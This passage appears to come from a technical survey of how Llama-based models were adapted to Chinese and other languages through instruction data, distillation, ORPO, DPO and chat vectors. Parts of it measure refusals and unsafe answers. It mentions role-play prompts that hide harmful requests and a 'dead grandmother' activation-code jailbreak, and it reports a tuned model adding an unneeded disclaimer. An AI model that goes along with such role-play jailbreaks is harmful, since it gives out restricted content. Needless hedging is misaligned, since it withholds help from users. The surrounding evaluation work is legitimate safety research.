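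Ji and colleagues tuned the same 7B LLaMA, with an extended Chinese vocabulary, on different combinations of instruction data to find out which data helped most. ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 Chinese prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores leave out maths and code because the researchers did not trust ChatGPT to grade them.

| Instruction data | Score |
|---|---|
| Chinese Alpaca data with GPT-3.5 answers | 0.642 |
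| Chinese Alpaca data with GPT-4 answers | 0.693 |
| Both sets, in Chinese | 0.679 |
| Both sets, in English | 0.659 |
| Both sets in Chinese, plus ShareGPT | 0.670 |
| Both sets in English, plus ShareGPT | 0.668 |
| Both sets in Chinese, plus ShareGPT and 500,000 BELLE items | 0.762 |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.824 |

GPT-4's answers were better training data than GPT-3.5's. Adding the GPT-3.5 answers to the GPT-4 answers doubled the amount of data but lowered the score. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to quality. Translation may be part of the reason, because the GPT-3.5 answers were machine-translated from English, while GPT-4 wrote its answers in Chinese.

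English instructions worked nearly as well as Chinese ones on this all-Chinese test. Adding ShareGPT, which contains chats in both languages, shrank the gap to 0.002. A model that learns to follow instructions in English also follows them in Chinese, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. The test did not measure refusals separately, so the comparison provides no evidence about them.

The 500,000 BELLE items raised the score by far the most, from 0.670 to 0.762. Ji and colleagues warn that part of this gain may come from the items being similar to the test. ChatGPT also both generated the BELLE items and judged the answers, so the model may have learned to write the kind of answer ChatGPT scores highly. The result is therefore weak evidence that half a million more items would help real users this much.

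### Twelve Chinese datasets compared

Si and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Bloom, which they chose because it did better than LLaMA in Chinese. They tuned it with LoRA on each of twelve datasets. The instruction test comes from the BELLE project, and ChatGPT judges the answers. The exam is a set of Chinese multiple-choice questions in medicine, law, psychology and education. This table shows some of the scores out of 100.

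| Dataset | Items | Instruction test | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 4.0 |
| BELLE | 1.54 million | 59.2 | 17.8 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 49,000 | 58.1 | 19.1 |
| Firefly (23 converted tasks and some BELLE data) | 1.65 million | 56.7 | 17.8 |
| ShareGPT, Chinese part | 158,000 | 53.6 | 10.5 |
| COIG, translated part | 66,000 | 45.7 | 16.1 |
| pCLUE | 1.2 million | 40.0 | 21.9 |
| COIG, correction dialogues | 68,000 | 25.2 | 8.3 |

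Data from OpenAI's models raised the instruction score, while most converted language tasks lowered it. ChatGPT, which judged the answers, exaggerated this difference because it tended to mark down short answers, and converted tasks teach a model to be brief. Two versions of Bloom that other developers had tuned on such tasks averaged 83 and 58 words per answer, against 481 for the original. On the exam, where questions need short answers, the converted tasks in pCLUE gave better results than the OpenAI-generated data in BELLE.

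Some of the damage was real, though. Si and colleagues asked each tuned model to turn three sentences, about fine weather, growing crops and a hard-working farmer, into a logical paragraph. The model tuned on Alpaca-GPT4 linked them sensibly, but the one tuned on pCLUE returned only the sentence about crops. The model tuned on COIG's correction dialogues, in which a teacher repeatedly corrects a student, apologised and told the user, "your understanding is mistaken".

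The study also tested two additions to the Alpaca-GPT4 data. Adding worked reasoning translated from English raised the maths score from 36.8 to 41.7 and the code score from 53.7 to 60.8, but left the average almost unchanged. Adding COIG's "human value" items, which include questions about online abuse and discrimination, lowered the instruction score from 58.1 to 57.2 and the exam score from 19.1 to 15.7. The study did not measure whether these items made the model safer.

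Alpaca-GPT4 was the only dataset tried on all the models. It helped LLaMA about as much as it helped Bloom, raising LLaMA's instruction score from 32.8 to 43.7. But it lowered the score of ChatGLM, a Chinese-English chat model that had already had preference training, from 63.4 to 61.0. Instruction data that would improve a base model can therefore make a finished chat model worse.

### What a model takes over from its teacher

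In distillation, one model (the teacher) writes the training answers for another (the student). *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied open models trained on the output of commercial ones. It found that this training improved style, persona and instruction following, but that the models still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

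A later experiment gave a similar result. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the data they used to measure similarity to GPT-4o. On one set of prompts, overall similarity rose from 3.55 to 4.22 out of 5 between the first and third training pass. After each pass, the model resembled GPT-4o most in style and least in content.

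Models also seem to learn refusals from the model that generated their training data. Meta gave the first LLaMA no safety training, yet when Cui and colleagues asked Chinese Alpaca how to make money from network vulnerabilities, all three versions they tested refused. The 13B model began with "As an AI language model", a stock ChatGPT phrase. The 33B model added legal ways to earn money, such as selling handmade goods. The refusals most likely come from the ChatGPT-generated data, since the team used no preference training, but they did not test this by removing that data.

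The same habit can appear where it isn't wanted. When asked to describe the future of transport, the LLaMA that Si and colleagues tuned on GPT-4's answers began with a disclaimer that, as an AI assistant, it could not determine future traffic conditions, then answered the question anyway. A model trained on another model's answers copies its cautious wording along with its refusals, and the training loss provides no signal about when caution is appropriate beyond what the examples show.

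Student models may also copy the teacher's name. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, asked 16 models indirect questions about who made them. Depending on the model, it directly claimed a false identity in 0 to 82 percent of conversations. MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model, had the highest rate, and Llama 3.3 70B was close to zero. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A model's false claim to be another model is poor evidence that it was trained on that model's output. Lee and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B falsely claimed another identity in 29 percent of attempts, and Meta's chat version in 8 percent. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the rates were 21 percent for the base version and zero for the chat version. Lee and colleagues interpret high rates as a sign of distillation, but a base model may be continuing web text that contains many ChatGPT conversations.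 Developers can also train a model to identify itself correctly. The data for *Steel-LLM* (2025), a small Chinese model, include a set of "Who are you?" questions for this purpose. Krishna and Jain call their evidence correlational, and saw the rate fall from 74 to 14 percent between two Qwen versions.

The teacher model's mistakes also enter the data. In one answer from a collection made for the Chinese model MOSS, from the same period as BELLE, an OpenAI model calls paper-cutting China's oldest form of calligraphy and painting and traces it to 220 BC. Paper-cutting is neither calligraphy nor painting, and the date is earlier than any surviving paper. A model trained on this answer is more likely to repeat the error.

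Translated data can bring in assumptions from the source culture, such as a recipe that gives the oven temperature in Fahrenheit. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, measured the effect with Aya, a collection that volunteers wrote in their own languages. They tuned Llama 2 7B and seven other models on either 3,944 items written in Chinese or the same number translated from English. On C-Eval and CMMLU, exams written in Chinese, the models tuned on original Chinese data did better in most cases. Translated maths and general knowledge tests showed no clear difference, so a developer who tests only on translated exams could miss the problem.

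To separate bad translation from missing local knowledge, Chen and colleagues translated the Chinese items into English and back. This added two rounds of translation errors but kept the Chinese subject matter, and models trained on the result still did better than models trained on data translated once from English. This suggests local knowledge matters more than clean wording. Data from Chinese speakers also contain assumptions, as Taiwan's Academia Sinica found in 2023 when its Llama 2 model gave its nationality as Chinese.

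### Small careful sets or large ones

The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that instruction tuning mostly teaches style, so a small set of good examples should be enough. It was introduced with LIMA, an English collection of 1,000 items. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) lists LIMA's sources as sites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, plus some items written by hand. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about the best amount of data.

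The most striking Chinese result in favour of small sets involves Ruozhiba, a forum for puns, absurd questions and logical traps. Liang and colleagues tuned models on each source in COIG-CQIA separately, and GPT-4o graded the answers:

| Training data | Items | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruozhiba | 240 | 42.7 | 83.5 |
| wikiHow | 1,876 | 18.6 | 30.2 |
| Balanced subset of COIG-CQIA | 12,687 | 43.5 | 70.3 |
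| All of COIG-CQIA | About 45,000 | 41.9 | 68.7 |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the traps train logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the judge, GPT-4o, may have preferred answers that sounded like GPT-4's. The questions came from the forum, but GPT-4 wrote the answers, with people pointing out the traps and asking again until it got them right. Most answers from the other sources came from websites. Testing this explanation would take either human graders or a judge from another model family, as well as another model's answers to the same 240 questions.

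Their other results favour quality less strongly. When they fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on equal amounts of data, it averaged 74.8 with COIG-CQIA's balanced subset and 73.8 with Firefly, which includes converted tasks. The subset was much better for maths and Firefly much better for rewriting, so the choice depends on what the model is for. All seven sets they tried lowered Qwen2's C-Eval score, from 83.2 to between 69.5 and 78.9. This fits the view that instruction tuning adds little knowledge, and it can evidently make existing knowledge harder to retrieve.

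How much data a model needs seems to depend on how well it already knows Chinese. Liang and colleagues found that Yi-6B, a Chinese-made model, improved rapidly up to 24,000 items and then levelled off, while Llama 2 7B kept improving through the whole collection. Zhao and colleagues' scores fit this pattern. After 1,000 instructions, Open Chinese LLaMA was much closer to its final score than the original LLaMA was to its own.

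For a Llama model trained on little Chinese, a large instruction set partly does the work of continued pretraining, because the model also learns Chinese from the answers. A thousand good examples may be enough for a model that already writes Chinese well. The results of Si and colleagues suggest that even then it is better to collect good answers than more answers, since a model trained on 49,000 answers from GPT-4 scored within about a point of one trained on 1.54 million from an older model.

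### Chinese instruction data since 2025

Developers still use the 2023 collections. *Chinese-Vicuna* (2025), a Llama-based project, merged BELLE with the multilingual set Guanaco to get nearly 700,000 items. Guanaco's 534,530 items cost about 6,000 dollars to generate, or roughly one cent each. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists BELLE and Firefly as representative Chinese datasets.

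Some newer Chinese instruction data is generated by Chinese models instead of ChatGPT. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*, criticise Firefly for its short, single-turn exchanges and note that only about 10 percent of Infinity-Instruct, a newer collection with millions of items, is Chinese. Their own set, Smoltalk-chinese, has about 70,000 conversations, some on safety questions, generated by Chinese models including DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B. A 2-billion-parameter model scored higher on AlignBench, a Chinese test of answer quality, when trained on Smoltalk-chinese than when trained on 100,000 Chinese items from Infinity-Instruct or a 200,000-item set generated by Qwen2. A model trained on Smoltalk-chinese would presumably copy the refusals and manner of the Chinese models instead of ChatGPT's, but Yu and colleagues did not test for that.

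Newer sets also tend to serve narrower purposes. *WenyanGPT* (2025) used 1.85 million items for Classical Chinese. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) describes a set of 1,500 synthetic examples, 300 for each of five tasks. One task teaches the model to correct a false premise before answering, and another teaches it to translate into Traditional Chinese without switching to another language.

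Many of the 2026 sets include written-out reasoning before the answer. *CSRP* (2026) converted existing collections of Chinese spelling and grammar errors into 269,000 such items. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) has 36,745 items, each with reasoning in Cantonese. Nearly a fifth of them teach the model to select and rewrite training text, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning and answers for those. Where human raters disagreed, *Chinese-Jev* (2026) trains the model to match the spread of their ratings rather than a single correct answer.

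The terms of many commercial teacher models also forbid using their output to train competing systems, as Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-SFT*. They built a dataset of 502,818 items that can be used commercially, covering five European languages but not Chinese. They report that models trained on it did especially well on safety tests.

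## How are human preferences and refusals carried into Chinese?

Instruction tuning shows a model only good answers, while preference training also shows it worse ones. The first Chinese adaptations did not include preference training. Later developers either trained on pairs of better and worse answers in Chinese or copied the effect of Meta's preference training from the English chat model. Copying carried refusals over to Chinese prompts with almost no extra work, but the models often refused in English.

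### RLHF, DPO and ORPO

Most preference training uses preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

RLHF begins with the reward model $r$, which gives any answer a score. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, describe the usual recipe, in which the reward model learns to make this probability large for the pairs in the data:

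$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the assistant from before this stage. Without the penalty, the assistant could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

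Direct preference optimization (DPO) does the same job without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the model that would solve the RLHF problem perfectly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

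$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so a model's own probabilities imply a reward for every answer. When this expression replaces $r$ in the first formula, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because both answers have the same prompt. The developer can then train the model $\pi_\theta$ directly on the pairs with this loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

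The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer 148 times as likely as before and the rejected one 1/148 as likely, the bracket equals 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results at least as good as those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning.

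Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also removes the reference model and combines instruction tuning and preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, designed it to fix a weakness of instruction tuning. They trained a small model on only the chosen answers from an English preference set and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. The usual loss raises the probability of the right tokens but has no specific penalty for the tokens of a bad answer, which often resembles the good one. ORPO adds such a penalty:

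$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{OR}}, \qquad L_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the instruction-tuning loss on the chosen answer, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $P$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so long answers don't score lower just for being long. If $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.25. The ratio of these odds is 4, which makes $L_{\text{OR}}$ 0.22, and a higher ratio would make it smaller.

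### Why early Chinese models skipped this stage

RLHF was the standard method in early 2023, but it was difficult for a small team. According to *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a team has to decide what counts as a good answer, collect human judgements and keep several large models in memory at once. The reward model can also overfit its data, and the reinforcement learning can become unstable. DPO simplified training, but it came out two months after the first Chinese Llama projects began and still needed preference pairs in Chinese.

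Few such pairs existed. *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier Chinese collections of 3,000 to 344,000 items each. Only one came with evidence of its quality from a model trained on it. One English collection, from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, had 10.8 million items.

The early teams also had a cheap substitute in the answers of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences.

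Some teams still skipped preference training after DPO and ORPO became available. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca team built *Llama 3 Chinese 8B Instruct*, released under HFL, from a base model with continued pretraining in Chinese, then tuned it on five million instruction items. The team's description of the model mentions no preference stage.

### Llama3-Chinese-Chat

In April 2024 Shenzhi Wang and Yaowei Zheng skipped continued pretraining and started from Meta's own chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They mainly wanted to correct its tendency to answer Chinese questions in English and to mix the two languages in one reply.

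The developers trained all the model's weights with ORPO on Chinese and English preference pairs. The first version used about 20,000 pairs and the second about 100,000, which improved role play, maths and use of software tools. Version 2.1, released a week after the second, put fewer English words into Chinese answers. A 70B model followed in May, and a version built on Llama 3.1 in July. A copy of the Llama 3.1 version's description on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists the same method with three passes through the data instead of two.

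Wang and Zheng set $\lambda$ to 0.05, while Hong and colleagues had used 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models. The penalty for rejected answers therefore had little weight, and most of the training was ordinary imitation of the chosen ones. Wang and Zheng report that both language problems became much rarer, but they give sample answers rather than counts. They also had no second model trained only on the chosen answers, so how much the penalty contributed is unclear.

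The choice of ORPO also matters for safety. DPO would have used Meta's chat model as its reference model, so the loss would have discouraged large departures from Meta's behaviour. ORPO has no reference model, so Meta's refusals could survive only if training made small changes to the weights or the new data also included refusals.

The model still refused some requests. When a user asked in Chinese how to make morphine for a patient in pain, it refused, and it refused again when the user replied that the patient might die. It also declined, in English, to play a dead grandmother who recites Windows activation codes. The developers chose these samples, so they are poor evidence of how often the model refuses.

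The samples also include factual mistakes in fluent Chinese. When a user asked whether the Jade Emperor, the ruler of heaven in Chinese mythology, lives in the stratosphere or the troposphere, the model sensibly answered that the myths do not use these terms. It then placed the stratosphere at 50 to 80 kilometres, which is the height of the mesosphere.

### Answering in the wrong language

When a model answers in the wrong language or mixes languages, researchers call it language confusion. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025) tested ORPO as a remedy in Korean, using two small open models that are not Llamas. For each Korean prompt, the chosen answer was in Korean and the rejected one in English. The researchers measured the share of sentences in the models' answers that were at least 90 percent Korean.

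For the larger model, OLMo2 7B, ORPO raised this share from 93.8 to 99.9 percent at a common setting for randomness. At a much higher setting, where the model picks unlikely tokens more often, the share rose from 30.4 to 98.8 percent. Scores on a Korean knowledge test did not drop noticeably. ORPO did far better than DPO but only matched or slightly beat instruction tuning that used just the Korean answers. If Chinese works the same way, most of Llama3-Chinese-Chat's improvement may come from training on good Chinese answers, and little from comparing them with bad ones.

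Newer models still have this problem. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show Llama 3.1 8B Instruct putting Ukrainian words into a Korean answer in *TLPO*. They argue that DPO and ORPO are too coarse for such errors, because a rejected answer may be correct apart from a few words, and training on whole answers also makes the correct parts less likely.

Choo and colleagues' method changes the model only at the point of error, the first token in the wrong language. It takes the most likely candidates for that position and extends each by three tokens to see which language results, since one character can take several tokens. Training then makes the candidates in the right language more likely and the others less likely. Choo and colleagues tested this on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They report more consistent language than with instruction tuning,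 DPO or ORPO, without the loss of accuracy on other tasks.

One of the two test settings ignores English words, because English abbreviations and technical terms are normal in other languages. A Chinese answer about programming that avoided all English would be worse for most readers, so developers probably shouldn't try to eliminate English words entirely.

### The chat vector

Huang and colleagues found a way to reuse Meta's preference training without repeating it. They subtract the weights of a base model from those of the chat model made from it. The result is the chat vector, $\tau$:

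$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then add it to a version of the same base model that has had continued pretraining (CP) in Chinese:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{CP}} + \tau$$

The arithmetic is done separately for each weight and requires no training. If a weight is 0.50 in Llama 2, 0.53 in Llama 2-Chat and 0.48 in the Chinese model, its new value is 0.48 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.51.

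The reason for requiring a shared base model becomes clearer when the second formula is written out in full:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{CP}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The new model is Llama 2 plus the weight changes from training on Chinese text and those from Meta's chat training. Both sets of changes start from the same model, so a given weight still has roughly the same function in each version. The weights of two networks trained separately from scratch would not match up this way, even if the networks had the same size and shape, and adding one network's changes to the other would be close to adding noise. The method also assumes that the two sets of changes do not interfere with each other much, which only testing can establish.

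Extending a model's vocabulary makes the vector harder to add, because the model's embedding and output matrices no longer have the same number of rows as the vector's. For Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model built on Mistral's 7B model, Huang and colleagues left out both matrices and added the vector, multiplied by 0.5, to the remaining weights. The resulting model scored 7.77 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version.

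### What the vector did to refusals

For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Their instruction data had about 80,000 items generated by GPT-4, plus some translation and summarisation examples. They then gave four versions of the model 200 Chinese prompts from each of seven risk categories and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers were safe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in four categories and the percentage of answers to all the safety prompts that were written in Chinese.

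| Version of Traditional Chinese Llama 2 13B | Insults | Unfairness | Crime | Privacy | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 | 99.9 |
| Chat vector alone | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 62.6 |
| Instruction tuning, then chat vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Llama 2-Chat retrained on the same Chinese data | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 99.9 |

The vector cut unsafe answers to insult prompts from 132 out of 200 to 27, and to 15 when combined with instruction tuning. The last row shows the results of training Meta's chat model on Chinese instead. That model did as well as the vector alone on insults but worse on unfairness, crime and privacy, because the retraining had undone some of Meta's safety training.

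One question was where to get drugs. The instruction-tuned model listed ways to get them, and the retrained chat model suggested pharmacies, the black market and the internet. The model with only the vector refused, but in English, while the model with both instruction tuning and the vector refused in Chinese.

The vector gave less protection against prompts that hide a harmful request in a role play. On 1,000 of these prompts, 46.6 percent of the instruction-tuned model's answers were unsafe. The rate was 23.0 percent with the vector alone but 32.1 percent with both the vector and instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not always make the vector work better. The combined rate was also slightly worse than the retrained chat model's 31.3 percent.

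The vector also made the model more helpful. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to 80 general questions on a 10-point scale, treating its own answers as perfect. The average was 6.13 with instruction tuning alone, 7.03 with the vector alone and 7.37 with both. The model with both could also recall information from earlier in a conversation, although its instruction data contained only single exchanges.

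In a smaller test with Llama 2 7B, instruction tuning in Chinese severely weakened the model's English. It scored 1.64 in English, against 7.91 for Meta's chat model and 7.04 for the Chinese model with the vector. Huang and colleagues also report that the vector preserved knowledge, but their evidence is weak because all three models they compared scored between 25.9 and 27.3 percent on a Chinese multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25 percent.

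Vectors from two other chat models built on Llama 2 gave similar helpfulness scores in Chinese. Meta's vector also worked on a Korean Llama 2, which scored 6.08 with it and 4.15 with instruction tuning.

### Refusals in English

Huang and colleagues then applied the vector to Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which they list as a Llama 2 model, and to Chinese-Alpaca 13B, its instruction-tuned version. This time the model with the vector alone usually answered in English. The table shows the effect of adding all or half of the vector. Its first two columns are percentages, and its last is GPT-4's helpfulness score.

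| Version of Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Unsafe answers to insult prompts | Safety answers in Chinese | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector alone | 2.5 | 20.9 | 7.07 |
| Half the vector alone | 47.5 | 99.9 | 4.61 |
| Instruction tuning | 5.0 | 100 | 7.58 |
| Instruction tuning, then whole vector | 2.0 | 48.1 | 7.86 |
| Instruction tuning, then half the vector | 1.5 | 100 | 7.89 |

With the whole vector, 2.5 percent of answers to insult prompts were unsafe, but only 20.9 percent of answers across all the safety prompts were in Chinese. GPT-3.5's instructions covered safety but not language, so an English refusal to a Chinese user could count as a success. The low unsafe rate is therefore mostly evidence of how the model behaves in English.

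Halving the vector made the model answer in Chinese again, but unsafe answers to insult prompts jumped to 47.5 percent. Helpfulness also collapsed, so half the vector was not enough to turn this base model into an assistant. The model had probably answered in English because Meta did its chat training mostly in English. The vector, which is the difference between the two sets of weights, would then carry a tendency to reply in English as well as a tendency to refuse, and scaling it down would weaken both. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

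Instruction tuning followed by adding half the vector avoided both problems. All the safety answers were in Chinese, and 1.5 percent of the answers to insult prompts were unsafe. But instruction tuning alone had already reached 5.0 percent, so the vector only reduced unsafe answers from 10 to 3 out of 200. The Traditional Chinese model had an unsafe rate of 66.0 percent after its own instruction tuning. The two models had different instruction data, which may have affected refusals here more than the vector did.

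Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for finding the best multiple of the vector. Automatic tools did almost all the scoring, with no human raters. The researchers also could not compare the vector with RLHF done directly in Chinese, because Meta has not released its preference data, so they leave open whether the vector can replace RLHF.

### Can an English reward model judge Chinese answers?

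Another way to reuse English preferences is to transfer the reward model. Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They tested this with Google models on summaries in six languages and conversation in three. Human raters preferred the improved answers to the originals in up to about 70 percent of cases. English was usually a good language to transfer from.

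A reward model trained in a different language from the assistant's sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model may overrate particular words. An assistant writing in the same language can learn to overuse those words for a higher score, while one writing in another language rarely uses them. Their tests did not include Chinese.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on 86,000 English preference pairs and another on the same pairs machine-translated into Chinese, both starting from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The table shows how often each model picked the better of two answers on a test translated into Chinese. Guessing would score 50 percent.

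| Training language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.7 | 64.0 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 70.2 |
| Chinese | 68.7 | 59.9 | 81.2 | 52.6 | 65.6 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that English works as a common language for reward models. In Chinese, the English reward model beats the Chinese one only because of its reasoning score, a category that includes a lot of programming. Without that category, the Chinese model would lead by 69.9 to 67.1. On ordinary chat, the English model was barely better than guessing. When the team used each reward model to choose preference pairs for Qwen2.5 7B and trained it on them with DPO, the results in Chinese were equally good.

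The near-tie on safety is encouraging for refusals because it suggests that a reward model can learn in English which answers are harmful and recognise them in Chinese. But the Chinese training data and test were both translations, so the experiment cannot detect preferences that Chinese speakers don't share with English speakers.

### Chinese preference data since 2025

COIG-P is a much larger Chinese collection, built with almost no human labelling. Its 92,784 questions come mainly from Chinese websites such as Zhihu and Baidu's question-and-answer service, with some from a civil service exam and some translated from English. Fifteen Chinese and American models wrote answers, and eight of them scored the results. COIG-P includes randomly drawn pairs of answers whose scores differed by more than a set threshold, about a million pairs in all. Two postgraduate students checked 240 pairs and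 approved 91 percent.

The team then used DPO to train several models on the data. A Llama 3 8B that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had already instruction-tuned rose from 3.83 to 4.30 out of 10 on AlignBench. The stronger Qwen2.5 7B gained less, from 5.90 to 6.02. The team also trained one Qwen2 7B chat model on six different Chinese collections:

| Preference data | Pairs | AlignBench score |
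|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.96 |
| CVALUES | 145,000 | 3.54 |
| HH-RLHF-CN | 344,000 | 3.79 |
| Zhihu-RLHF-3k | 3,000 | 4.75 |
| Huozi | 16,000 | 4.75 |
| ZAKE | 77,000 | 5.11 |
| COIG-P | 1,006,000 | 5.47 |

Four of the five older collections, including the two largest, made the model worse, so the problem was not a lack of data. COIG-P's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o judged the test and had also written and scored answers for COIG-P. *COIG-P* also reports a score of 5.37 for the same model elsewhere.

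The team also trained a Chinese reward model, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On 1,040 pairs of answers that people had checked, it picked the better answer 69.7 percent of the time, against 86.7 percent for GPT-4o. Two older reward models built on Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, scored only 44.1 and 55.6 percent. The same two had scored 69.6 and 73.1 percent in Chinese on the translated test that Hong and colleagues used, so translated tests may exaggerate how well English preferences transfer. However, the newer test also has different tasks, and the new reward model was trained on pairs made in the same way as the test, which gave it an advantage.

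None of this measures refusals. COIG-P covers chat, logic, maths, fiction, role play and code, but not safety, and the annotators excluded questions on sensitive topics such as sex and politics from the reward model test. AlignBench has no safety category either. CVALUES, a collection about safety and social responsibility, came last in the comparison, which could not have detected any improvement it made in those areas.

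## How have Llama models been adapted to other languages?

Developers working on other languages mostly followed the Chinese approach of continued pretraining and then instruction tuning, often with an extended vocabulary. They usually had far less text, and few or no instructions written in their language. In a controlled experiment on Basque, plain Basque text mattered most, and Meta's chat model was a better starting point than its base model. Since 2025, developers have increasingly built on Chinese models, above all Alibaba's Qwen, instead of Llama.

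### Four adaptations compared

*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes the training of Swallow, a Japanese version of Llama 2. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) presents an Arabic model made by the Saudi Data and AI Authority. Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 to Greek (*Krikri*, 2025), and Sainz, Perez and colleagues adapted it to Basque, which has no known relatives (*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, 2025).

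| Model | Started from | Vocabulary | Further next-token training | Instruction and preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow (Japanese) | Llama 2 | Extended | About 100 billion tokens, mostly Japanese | Not part of the study |
| ALLaM (Arabic) | Llama 2 | Extended | Arabic mixed with English, plus translated text | Instruction tuning and extensive preference training |
| Llama-Krikri (Greek) | Llama 3.1 8B | Extended | About 110 billion tokens, over half of them Greek | Human and synthetic instructions and preference pairs |
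| Latxa Instruct (Basque) | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B and 70B | Unchanged | 3.5 billion tokens of Basque | Instructions generated by Llama itself; no preference training |

Swallow's larger vocabulary meant that processing Japanese took less computation, and it did not lower the model's scores except on summarisation. Chinese Mixtral performed worse with a larger vocabulary, but Swallow was trained on about 14 times as much text, which may be why adding tokens hurt its performance less.

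Developers normally add all the new tokens at once. *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) describes adding Arabic tokens in stages during training, a method modelled on how people learn a second language. Its developers tested the method on the much smaller TinyLLaMA, then used it to train AraLLaMA, another Arabic Llama. AraLLaMA generates Arabic three times as fast as its predecessor.

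Bari and colleagues mixed English into ALLaM's training text and report no catastrophic forgetting of English. They added translated text to help the model connect what it knew in Arabic with what it knew in English. ALLaM set new records on several Arabic tests, including an Arabic version of MMLU. Bari and colleagues also found that extensive preference training could make a model outperform larger ones with poorer alignment.

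Llama-Krikri covers Modern Greek, English, Ancient Greek and polytonic text, the older Greek spelling with several kinds of accent. Roussis and colleagues addressed the shortage of Greek chat data partly with Magpie, a method that has a chat model write both sides of a conversation. The model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, then writes a plausible request and answers it. The researchers also wrote three new public tests for Greek chat models, and report clear improvements over comparable Greek and multilingual models.

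### What is harder than in Chinese

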